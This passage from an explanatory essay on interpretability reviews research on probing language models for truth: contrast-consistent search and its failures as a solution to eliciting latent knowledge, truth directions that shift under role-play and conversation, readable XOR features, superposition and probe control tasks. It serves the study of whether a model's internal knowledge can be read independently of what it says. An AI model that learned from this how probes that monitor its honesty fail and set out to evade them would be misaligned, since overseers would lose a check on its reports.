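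For example, let *h* be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats insects?" both have fourteen letters, so this probe assigns "yes" a probability of 1 for both. The loss is zero in each case, which is the lowest possible value.

This is because the loss only compares the two members of a pair with each other. The probe must choose one of them, but either choice will do, so all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to six hundred questions are perfectly consistent in this sense. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a slightly corrected loss, but the last two rows of the table show the idea, since the two probabilities can be swapped one question at a time without changing the loss.

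The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a weighted sum of activations could express them. Still, restricting probes to weighted sums does little to rule them out when there are few questions. Six hundred questions produce 1,200 lists of activations, and in a model with eight billion parameters each list has about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe then has more weights than conditions to meet, so it can fit almost any set of answers. There is little reason for the network to represent letter counts, so a probe that tracks them would probably fail on new questions, and the worrying features are those that a network does represent.

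### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features CCS picks up in practice, using three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They also ran two standard methods that, like CCS, use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

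They first took film reviews and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each contrast pair. On the unchanged reviews, CCS, PCA and k-means had all been good at telling positive from negative in Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and PCA and k-means separated them with high accuracy. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about sentiment was still present. It is odd that a linear probe can separate the two words, since both texts in a pair end in the same one. The dispute over why it can led to experiments on whether models represent such combinations (XORs) of features.

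Real datasets don't contain stray words like "banana", so the second experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on each review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict but not whether the review was positive. One mention of her view was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions, perhaps because of its fine-tuning.

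The probes may have found Alice's belief, which would make them small-scale human simulators. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues give a simpler explanation that fits equally well. The text contains the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's verdict and once in the proposed answer, and the probes may only detect whether the two words match.

The third experiment rules out this explanation because its prompts never state Alice's view of the question being tested. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did relatively well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. This experiment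 most resembles ELK, but its result is the least robust. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, and so did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. On T5-11B, the probes seem mainly to have learned whether a text was about a company.

The last comparison tested whether the consistency condition matters. PCA, applied to the differences within contrast pairs, ignores this condition, yet it made much the same predictions as CCS. In every case the two agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. If two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. Agreement above this level is weak evidence that the methods work the same way, since two real truth detectors would also tend to fail on the same hard questions. Stronger evidence comes from Scott Emmons, who had worked out from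 Burns and colleagues' results that PCA was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. The contrast pairs, not the consistency loss, seem to have produced most of the accuracy. But the two methods are not interchangeable, because only CCS followed the anti-capitalist Alice.

### What the proof settled without a model

Anyone who had read the definition of the loss could have written the proof the same day, without a model, data or a computer. It refuted the premise that consistency singles out knowledge, but it didn't show that CCS fails. Training might still settle on truth for some other reason, which is roughly what happened on unmodified film reviews.

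Experiments were necessary to find out which feature training learns. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that it learns the most prominent feature in the activations, and which feature was most prominent varied in ways that no theorem about the loss could predict. For instance, when they added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task on Chinchilla, the correct choice was more prominent than the added word, and PCA and k-means still found the correct choice.

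Under ARC's rules for ELK, the experiments are enough to reject CCS. Someone who only wants a method that usually works can reply that Farquhar and colleagues created the distractions themselves. Their test of three natural prompt wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, partly answers this objection. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally raised the accuracy of the probes. Farquhar and colleagues call this detail of the prompt irrelevant. That is debatable, since a question taken literally may have a different answer, but the result still leaves experimenters with no principle for choosing a prompt.

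A different response from Burns, which Farquhar and colleagues also discuss, is that a model may represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and then work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a long list, because a system that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Neither side has counted the features. More demanding consistency checks would eliminate the letter-counting and banana features, but not a feature that represents a character with coherent opinions, such as a well-informed human observer. Christiano and colleagues raised essentially the same doubt about consistency in 2021.

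### Truth directions in 2026

Most later work returned to probes trained on labeled statements and tested how widely they apply. The weights of such a probe define a direction in activation space, often called a truth direction. A direction that separated true statements from false ones across topics, wordings and situations would be a better candidate for representing what the model takes to be true than one that worked only on the probe's training data.

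Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false sentences almost perfectly. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. These early probes may respond to whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the right answer for a plain sentence but the wrong one for a negated sentence. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

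Probing at every layer also changed the interpretation of an earlier finding. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing dimension explains far more of the difference between true and false at layer 7 (about 0.38 of the variance, against 0.1), that the two explain about the same amount at layer 12, and that the other explains more in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their two dimensions seem to reflect a transition in the middle of the computation.

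Probes trained on simple facts also failed when the truth of a sentence depended on counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on such sentences reached an AUC of 0.82, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure. With three-step arithmetic, even probes trained for the task did poorly. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do this arithmetic, so it may not have represented whether the statements were true.

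A second group of experiments tested whether probe scores shift toward a character's beliefs when a model plays that character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected false statements that people of the time believed, for instance that light travels through an invisible aether, and scored them on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per figure produced convincing characters but raised the scores by only 0.05.

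Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with two stronger interventions. Open Character Training fine-tunes the model on a written constitution for the character and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The other intervention trains the model on harmful medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on narrow bad material makes a model misbehave much more widely. They also checked whether the models would stand by a false claim when challenged and reason from it when answering later questions.

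| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The behavior broadly supports the probe, or at least its separation of the first row from the other two. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.28 comes from different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities. The probe probably measures something besides truth. After the in-character training, the old errors scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is, and a respectable old theory is more plausible than a random falsehood.

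In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with this one. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B. To keep the probe from just tracking which answer the model was about to give, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then gave Gemma conversations written by other models, as though it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After that conversation, the probe still ranked the answers to general science questions correctly, but on questions about chakras it ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. Gemma's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero.

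A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, although the answers treated as factual in that case are open to dispute. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched back and forth with the speaker. Asking for a science-fiction story and receiving one had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues also reran CCS, and after long conversations it often did worse than chance even on general questions.

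A persona left the truth direction almost unchanged in one set of experiments, while a conversation reversed it in the other. The experiments used different models and probed activations at different places. The most interesting difference may be how openly the text presents the role as a pretense. Sturgeon and colleagues' main persona prompts name the character and the era, whereas the chakra conversation presents the claims as the assistant's own. A researcher could test whether this difference matters in a few days by giving one model the same false claims in both forms and using the same probe on each.

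Even if that test reconciled the numbers, they would still be hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues take a stable probe as evidence that the model is only playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues see the probe flip and also conclude that the model is playing a role, rather than that its beliefs have changed. Each reading is reasonable in context, but if role-play can explain both a stable probe and a reversed one, the probe alone cannot show whether a model believes something or is only playing a role. That requires other evidence, such as how the model responds to a challenge or how quickly the probe recovers. When the user in the chakra conversation asked the model to review the earlier answers and it criticized them, the scores moved part of the way back.

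### How far this is from the vault

Most of this research now addresses a different question from the one about the diamond: where in a network, and in what circumstances, a probe can tell true statements from false ones when the experimenter already knows which are which. ARC had described the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map an AI system's model of the world to a human's. None of these experiments includes a fact that the network has worked out and people have not, so none can show whether a probe has found the translator or the simulator. The probes that stayed stable under role-play show that a modern truth probe doesn't turn into a Darwin simulator, but they leave this question open because their training labels and test answers both agree with what a well-informed person today would say.

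The work has settled a narrower question by showing that consistency under negation does not identify a model's knowledge. It has also made the ELK problem more specific. In 2021 the only alternative to the honest reporter was a hypothetical one, the human simulator. Researchers have since found several alternatives in real networks, including word association in early layers, the opinion of a character in the prompt, and the role that a conversation assigns to the model. Anyone who proposes a new reporter can test it against each of these in an afternoon.

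Research on methods without labels has continued with a different aim. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns) draws out a model's skills without labels and matches training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions and mathematics. This is useful where labels are poor or expensive. But the paper measures success by performance on tasks that people can grade, so it doesn't separate what a model knows from what a very good human judge would say.

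An experiment closer to the vault example would give the labelers a known blind spot. The experimenter could train a reporter on labels that are systematically wrong, for instance because the labelers never notice one kind of tampering, and then check whether the reporter repeats their mistake or reports what happened. This could be done with a language model in a few days, and the result would be direct evidence about which kind of reporter training tends to produce. It would still leave out what worried Christiano and colleagues most, a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones, because a person could have stated the fact that the labelers miss.

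## What does it prove when a concept can be read out of a network?

An experiment from January 2024 found accurate linear probes for features that the network had no apparent reason to compute. This made being able to read a concept off a network's activations with a linear probe look like much weaker evidence than before that the network represents the concept. The experiment followed up on an odd result in Farquhar and colleagues' work on CCS, where a linear probe had separated "Banana" from "Shed" although both texts in each contrast pair ended in the same word.

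Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, noted in a comment thread that a plain banana detector should have a terrible loss. It would give both texts of a banana pair a probability of 1, but CCS penalizes pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. The consistency and confidence terms of the loss would each be 1, while a probe that always gives 0.5 has a total loss of only 0.25. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, answered that the probe had instead learned to detect whether a text either ends in "Banana" or proposes the negative answer, but not both. This is an exclusive or (XOR), written a ⊕ b.

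| Ending | Proposed answer | Ends in "Banana" (a) | Negative answer (b) | a ⊕ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 1 within each pair, so the loss is zero, and CCS classifies the banana pairs as "yes" and the shed pairs as "no". The normalization step in CCS doesn't prevent this. It removes the average difference between positive and negative texts, but the XOR is equally common in both groups, so normalization doesn't remove it.

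Shah suspected that this was more than a quirk of one dataset. If a model has directions for a, b and a ⊕ b, a later layer can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b with a weighted sum and a threshold. With only a and b, it can compute 14 of the 16 such functions, all except XOR and its negation. So a model that linearly represents two features might well represent their XOR too, even without an obvious use for it. Shah called the general claim speculation and did not expect it to hold for every pair of features. Marks thought it was "absolutely bonkers" and set out to refute it.

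### The experiment

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." and 1,500 negated ones such as "The city of Turin is not in Italy." Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", so each text had three yes-or-no features: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks saved LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream at layer 14 and at the final period, trained linear probes on 80 percent of the texts, and tested them on the rest.

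The pair that mattered most was "Alice" and "not", because it is hard to think of any use for knowing that a sentence either starts with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. By contrast, the XOR of whether a statement is true and whether it contains "not" tells you whether the city lies in the country, which is useful for a language model to compute. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues seem to have found this feature.

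Marks found a probe with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy for every XOR tried. The result held when the names moved to the end of the sentence, and when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Marks also took the negated and the plain statements separately and subtracted each group's average activation, so that no linear probe could tell whether "not" was present. Probes could still read the XORs involving "not", as Shah's explanation of the bananas requires, and Marks reported that Shah had been right.

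It is less clear how far this extends. One commenter tested another model on the XOR of the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the two separate features were over 90 percent accurate, but the XOR probe never got above 75 percent, which a probe can reach even if the model has no XOR direction. The commenter called this result preliminary.

### Why a readable XOR threatens ordinary probes

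Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always false. Score each feature +1 when it holds and −1 when it doesn't, and let x be the score of a ⊕ b. Where b is false, the XOR holds exactly when a does, so x = a. Where b is true, x = −a. If the two directions are at right angles and equally strong, they are equally useful in training, and the probe learns their sum:

b false: a + x = a + a = 2a

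b true: a + x = a − a = 0

On test data where b is true, the two contributions cancel, leaving only noise, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. Every distribution shift would have this effect. For example, a sentiment probe trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews would fail completely, because "is about a film" never varied in training. Here, a feature can make the probe fail just by staying constant in training, whereas the usual worry is about features correlated with the target, such as mentions of China in a list where most statements about China are true. Nobody can build a training set that varies everything a language model represents.

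Probes don't normally fail this badly. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, though transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. So at least one assumption in the argument must be false, most likely the assumption of equal strength. Before Marks ran any experiments, Shah had predicted that the direction for *a* would be more prominent than the one for the XOR, and that a probe trained only on texts ending in "banana" would still work on texts ending in "shed".

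An invented example shows how much a weaker XOR direction helps. Suppose the direction for a has strength 1 and the XOR direction has strength *r*. Each has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5. The best probe for the training data weights each direction by its strength. Its average score is ±(1 + r²) in training and ±(1 − r²) where b is true. The noise in the score has standard deviation 0.5 · √(1 + r²) in both cases. With r = 0.5, the average score is 1.25/0.559 = 2.24 standard deviations from zero in training and 0.75/0.559 = 1.34 where b is true.

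| Strength of the XOR direction (*r*) | Accuracy where b is false (training) | Accuracy where b is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

At half strength the probe still works, with a loss of about eight points, which looks much more like what happens in practice. The table also shows that a stronger XOR direction raises training accuracy, so the training data don't reveal the problem. The damage adds up across features. If four unrelated features are constant in training and all flip in the test data, and the XOR of each with *a* is present at half strength, the average score is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and accuracy is back at 50 percent.

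Marks had some evidence that XOR directions are weaker. In a PCA of the activations, "not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth component on. One commenter doubted that the difference in the plots was large enough to explain why probes generalize.

### What the shuffled network ruled out

A concept might be readable simply because a large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that almost anything can be read out somewhere. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within every weight matrix of LLaMA-2-13B and fitting the probes again. Shuffling preserves statistical properties of the weights, such as their typical size, but destroys what the model learned in training.

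The right baseline for this result is 75 percent, not 50. Two features have four combinations, all equally common here, and "at least one holds" agrees with XOR ("exactly one holds") in every case except when both hold. A linear probe can read "at least one holds" by adding the signals for a and b and setting a low cut-off, as long as the activations for each combination form a tight cluster. It can therefore reach 75 percent on XOR even if the network has no separate XOR feature.

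"Alice" and "not" were still readable in the shuffled network, as expected, because even a shuffled network starts from the same list of numbers each time the word "Alice" appears. Truth was not readable, and the XOR probe did not beat 75 percent. This is evidence against the idea that random mixing alone produced the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B.

Some accuracies in the shuffled network were well below 50 percent, which made several readers suspicious. Marks traced this to the way a small, perfectly balanced dataset was split. Suppose the dataset has five true and five false statements about India. If all five true ones end up in the training set with three of the false ones, the probe may learn to associate India with "true" and then mislabel the two test statements, which are both false. When Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts, the unusually low scores disappeared.

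Another commenter raised a more serious objection to the control, arguing that training pushes a model toward general-purpose activations that suit many tasks, so an untrained network is a poor test of whether XORs arise incidentally. On this view, XOR probes should perform worse in layers before the fourteenth, where the model has had fewer layers in which to build such activations. Fabien Roger, also commenting, sent artificial inputs through ten random layers and found that XORs were readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Transformers do carry redundant copies, though Roger was unsure whether they carry enough. So random mixing can produce readable XORs under some conditions, which the shuffled LLaMA apparently did not meet.

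### XORs as a by-product of other computation

The explanations that survive the control have trained networks producing XORs on the way to something else. A commenter called Hoagy offered the simplest. Suppose the network writes feature a into the activations slightly differently when b is also present, because both compete for the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). If *u* is the usual direction for a and *d* is the systematic difference, the network writes

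a·u + (a AND b)·d,

with a and b now equal to 0 or 1. A probe can read a AND b along *d*, and arithmetic does the rest:

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2·(a AND b).

Almost any interaction between two features would have this effect. A related idea is that a probe might add up weak signals from many useful features that each correlate slightly with a AND b. Marks gave this idea the most weight, but thought even this would be surprising for such arbitrary pairs.

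A theory published later in 2024 covers this case. Neural networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others, which is called superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network could compute with features stored this way. Their test problem was to make the AND of every pair of inputs readable at once when only a few inputs are on. They proved that a single layer with random weights does this if it is wide enough, with a reading error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*d* for *d* neurons.

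For a given pair of inputs, the proof sorts the neurons into those whose two weights have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. When both inputs are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. Because each neuron outputs zero if its total is negative, the first group has a higher average output than the second. With at most one input on, the averages are equal. Subtracting the second average from the first therefore gives the AND, and the XOR follows from the formula above.

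Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's finding, and they conclude that probes may detect concepts that the network never uses. But XORs can be read from their random layer, and they could not be read from the shuffled LLaMA. The most likely reason is that the signal for "Alice" was too weak in the shuffled network. Their theorem covers a layer that receives each feature cleanly. In Marks's experiment, "Alice" stood at the start of a sentence and Marks read the activations at the end, after about fourteen layers of scrambled weights had mixed it with everything in between. One could check this by amplifying the signal for "Alice" in the shuffled network to its level in the trained one and fitting the XOR probe again.

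Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained toy networks on the same problem, using one inexpensive GPU, and looked at what they learned. A typical network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons from which to read 4,950 ANDs. It did not assign particular neurons to particular pairs. Every neuron took part in every answer, and its weights had only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs a and b, that leaves four classes of neuron. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, B1 for a only, B2 for b only, and C for neither. With a constant of 0.05 added, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

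| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted sums of the four columns give both functions exactly:

a AND b = 4·(A − B1 − B2 + C)

a ⊕ b = (20/3)·(B1 + B2 − 2C)

Training rewarded only the first, but the second also becomes readable, as does every other yes-or-no function of a and b. Newgas's blog post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* adds that a and b need not belong to the same task. If a network does two unrelated tasks of this kind, spreading both over all its neurons may be more efficient, and combinations across the two tasks then become readable too. The example of "Alice" and "not" would fit this explanation.

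The same circuit suggests one reason probes still work. With these numbers, reading the XOR takes weights roughly twice as large overall as reading a alone. Standard training penalizes large weights in a probe, so it favors a probe that reads a. Equivalently, the XOR direction is about half as strong, which happens to be the value in the invented example. Newgas found a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer stayed frozen at random values, with an error worse only by a constant factor. This agrees with the theorem, and it means a probe's success on such a feature is weak evidence about what training put there. These results come from toy networks with clean inputs, and Newgas knew of no solid example of the circuit in a real language model.

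A commenter's proof also ruled out the most extreme version of Marks's worry, that every XOR of a model's features might be readable. With *n* features there are about 2ⁿ XORs of two or more of them, so the model would contain exponentially more features than anyone had thought. The proof showed that making them all perfectly readable takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800, more than the 5,120 in the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B. The proof does not rule out making every XOR of two features readable, because 25 features have only 300 pairs. Shah had guessed that XORs would become weaker as they combined more features.

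### Would a control task have caught it?

Shuffling the weights tests the network. A different control tests the probe, which might be powerful enough to succeed whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a task with random labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it fixed. Only the probe can learn such a task, since the network cannot have known the labels. The measure of interest is

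selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech, which is one reason linear probes are so common.

The obvious control for Marks's probes is to train a probe on random labels, one for each statement. A linear probe has enough weights to fit these labels in training, but it does no better than chance on new statements. The XOR probe, at close to 100 percent, would beat this control by about 50 points, a gap known as selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey of interpretability, high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". By that standard, the XOR probe's result would show that LLaMA-2-13B genuinely encodes whether a sentence starts with "Alice" XOR contains "not".

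A control closer to the original method gives a random label to each type of input. Marks's prompts come in four types, depending on whether they contain "Alice" and whether they contain "not", and there are 16 ways to label them. A linear probe can learn 14 of these from "Alice" and "not" alone. The remaining two are the XOR and its opposite, and the probes learned those as well. The XOR has a selectivity of about zero against this control, because it is itself one of the arbitrary labelings. The XOR result thus undermines the premise that success on a random task must come from the probe, since the activations may already separate the four types in every possible way.

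Earlier papers had also questioned this premise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) read out parts of speech by prompting the model instead of training a classifier, and scored 74 percent on the control task. Taken at face value, that score made prompting the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper concluded that activations can contain the information needed to learn labels even when those labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to how the control task is built. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label, which makes the task a poor stand-in for a language task.

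Newer control tasks target a particular shortcut, which seems better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position alone as the explanation, though the result still concerns only what the probe can read.

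### From readable to used

Marks defined "linearly represents" as "some linear probe is accurate", and noted that the term normally implies that the model uses the direction. Under the weaker definition, a model can count as representing a feature it doesn't use, if something else in the activations correlates perfectly with that feature in the data.

A network may be able to use a feature even if it doesn't, but being usable requires more than being readable by a probe. Hänni and colleagues call a feature weakly represented if some flat boundary separates the cases where it holds from those where it doesn't, however narrow the gap. Two such features may be useless to the network, because it can be impossible to read their AND even after another layer of computation. Under their stronger definition, a weighted sum has to reproduce the feature's value, 0 or 1, to within a small error on every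 input. Features that meet this definition can serve as inputs to further computation. Probe accuracy alone doesn't show which definition a feature meets. The choice of definition also changes how many features fit into a model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) found a quantitative gap between requiring that features be stored linearly and requiring that they also be linearly accessible.

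Testing whether the network uses a feature requires a causal intervention. For the XOR, one would push the activations along the probe's direction until the probe's classification flips, then check whether the model's output changes more than it does after an equally large push in a random direction. Marks did not run this test, and its results can mislead. For example, if the output does not change, the push may have been too small. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, perhaps because the network corrects minor errors.

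If the output does change, the XOR may still not be responsible. Wherever a network has readouts for a, b and a AND b, the XOR readout can be built from them by the formula given earlier, so its value can't change unless at least one of theirs does. In Newgas's circuit, pushing the neurons along the XOR weights (more B1 and B2, less C) sharply lowers the AND readout. If a later layer uses the AND, the output will change, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the network uses the XOR. A better test would look for later neurons that combine a, b and the AND in the proportions that make up an XOR, or for outputs that depend on the XOR after accounting for the effects of a and b.

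Whether a network "uses" a feature also depends on the inputs. Gwern, a writer on AI, suggested in the comments that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" would then be idle for statements about cities but available for a prompt that required it. Gwern predicted that pruning a network, or training a smaller one to imitate it, would remove such features, and that deleting them would make a model worse at learning new tasks from its prompt. Either result would show that the features have a function that no experiment on city statements could reveal.

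### Applying the standards for belief

Calling a representation a belief requires more than showing that the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a pattern in a model's activations is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. They point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce.

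Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief require an agent with something at stake. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts but cannot pay a language model. They also considered a model's behavior too limited to be very informative. This second reason is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder can infer a stable degree of belief from answers alone and agents work on projects for days. Researchers still have the advantage of access to a model's activations, and they have no comparable access to people.

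The XOR is a useful test of the standards because hardly anyone would say that LLaMA-2-13B believes its prompt either starts with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. A good set of standards should exclude the XOR, or at least explain what it lacks.

Accuracy does not exclude the XOR, because the probes are nearly perfect, far above the 75 percent baseline. Coherence requires the readouts to respect logic. For instance, the model should not tag both a statement and its negation as true. For the XOR, the three probes for a, b and a ⊕ b should fit together. If each is right 99 percent of the time, all three are right, and therefore consistent, on at least 97 percent of texts. Here coherence follows from accuracy and adds almost no evidence. It is a demanding standard only where nobody knows the right answers, which is also where the ELK problem arises.

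Uniformity, the requirement that a belief-like tag work the same way across subjects and kinds of text, is harder to meet. Marks found XOR probes in every setting but fitted a new probe each time, so it is unclear whether one direction would work in all of them. One could test this by training the probe for "Alice" XOR "not" on statements about cities and applying it unchanged to recipes or legal documents. Truth probes also have trouble meeting this standard. Lampinen and colleagues' probe failed badly, with its classifications of statements about chakras reversing during a conversation.

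The remaining question is whether the model uses the XOR, and here the evidence is weakest. The experiment doesn't link the XOR to anything the model writes, and the by-product explanations give reasons to expect no link. If the model uses a truth direction, flipping it should change both the answer to "Is that statement true?" and the conclusions the model draws from the statement. For the XOR of "Alice" and "not", it is hard to say which output should change.

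The same gap exists in less artificial cases. When Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first, it is accurate on a question whose answer the experimenters already know. A researcher who claims the model knows who makes the bus must also show that the same readout works for other subjects and that some of the model's behavior depends on it.

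## What can a small network show when a theory predicts the result in advance?

Nobody had predicted that LLaMA-2-13B would contain a readable XOR of "Alice" and "not", so when Marks found one, people argued about what it meant. In work on belief-state geometry, by contrast, a theory from physics first specified a shape, and researchers then trained a small network to see whether its activations would form that shape.

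People disagree about whether a system that only predicts the next token can have a model of the world. Some argue that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it. Others call language models stochastic parrots, which string likely words together without understanding anything. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a 2024 podcast interview, the neuroscientist Adam Shai complained that people kept having the same conversation because the concepts were slippery. He and Riechers, a physicist, wanted a version of the question that an experiment could answer.

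### What a good predictor has to track

Their version comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of chaos theory and studies the limits of prediction. The source of the data is modeled as a hidden Markov model (HMM), a machine with internal states. At each step the machine emits a symbol and either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Any source of text fits this description if the machine is allowed to have infinitely many states.

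To predict well, the observer has to work out which state the machine is probably in. Let *b* be the observer's belief, a list with one probability for each state. For each symbol *x*, let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a machine in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. After seeing *x*, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

new *b* = *b* · T(x) / (sum of the entries of *b* · T(x)).

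Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State A emits a 0 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3; otherwise they emit a 1. An observer initially gives each state probability 0.5, then sees a 0. The probability that the machine was in A when it emitted the 0 is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15) = 0.727. The machine may have moved since, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

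| Symbols seen so far | Belief that the machine is in A | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 0, 0 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 0, 1 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 1, 0 | 0.505 | 0.553 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order, and the more recent symbol counts for more.

On this account, a good predictor needs knowledge of how the machine works and a current belief about the machine's state. A network can store that knowledge in its weights, but the belief changes with every token, so it should show up in the activations.

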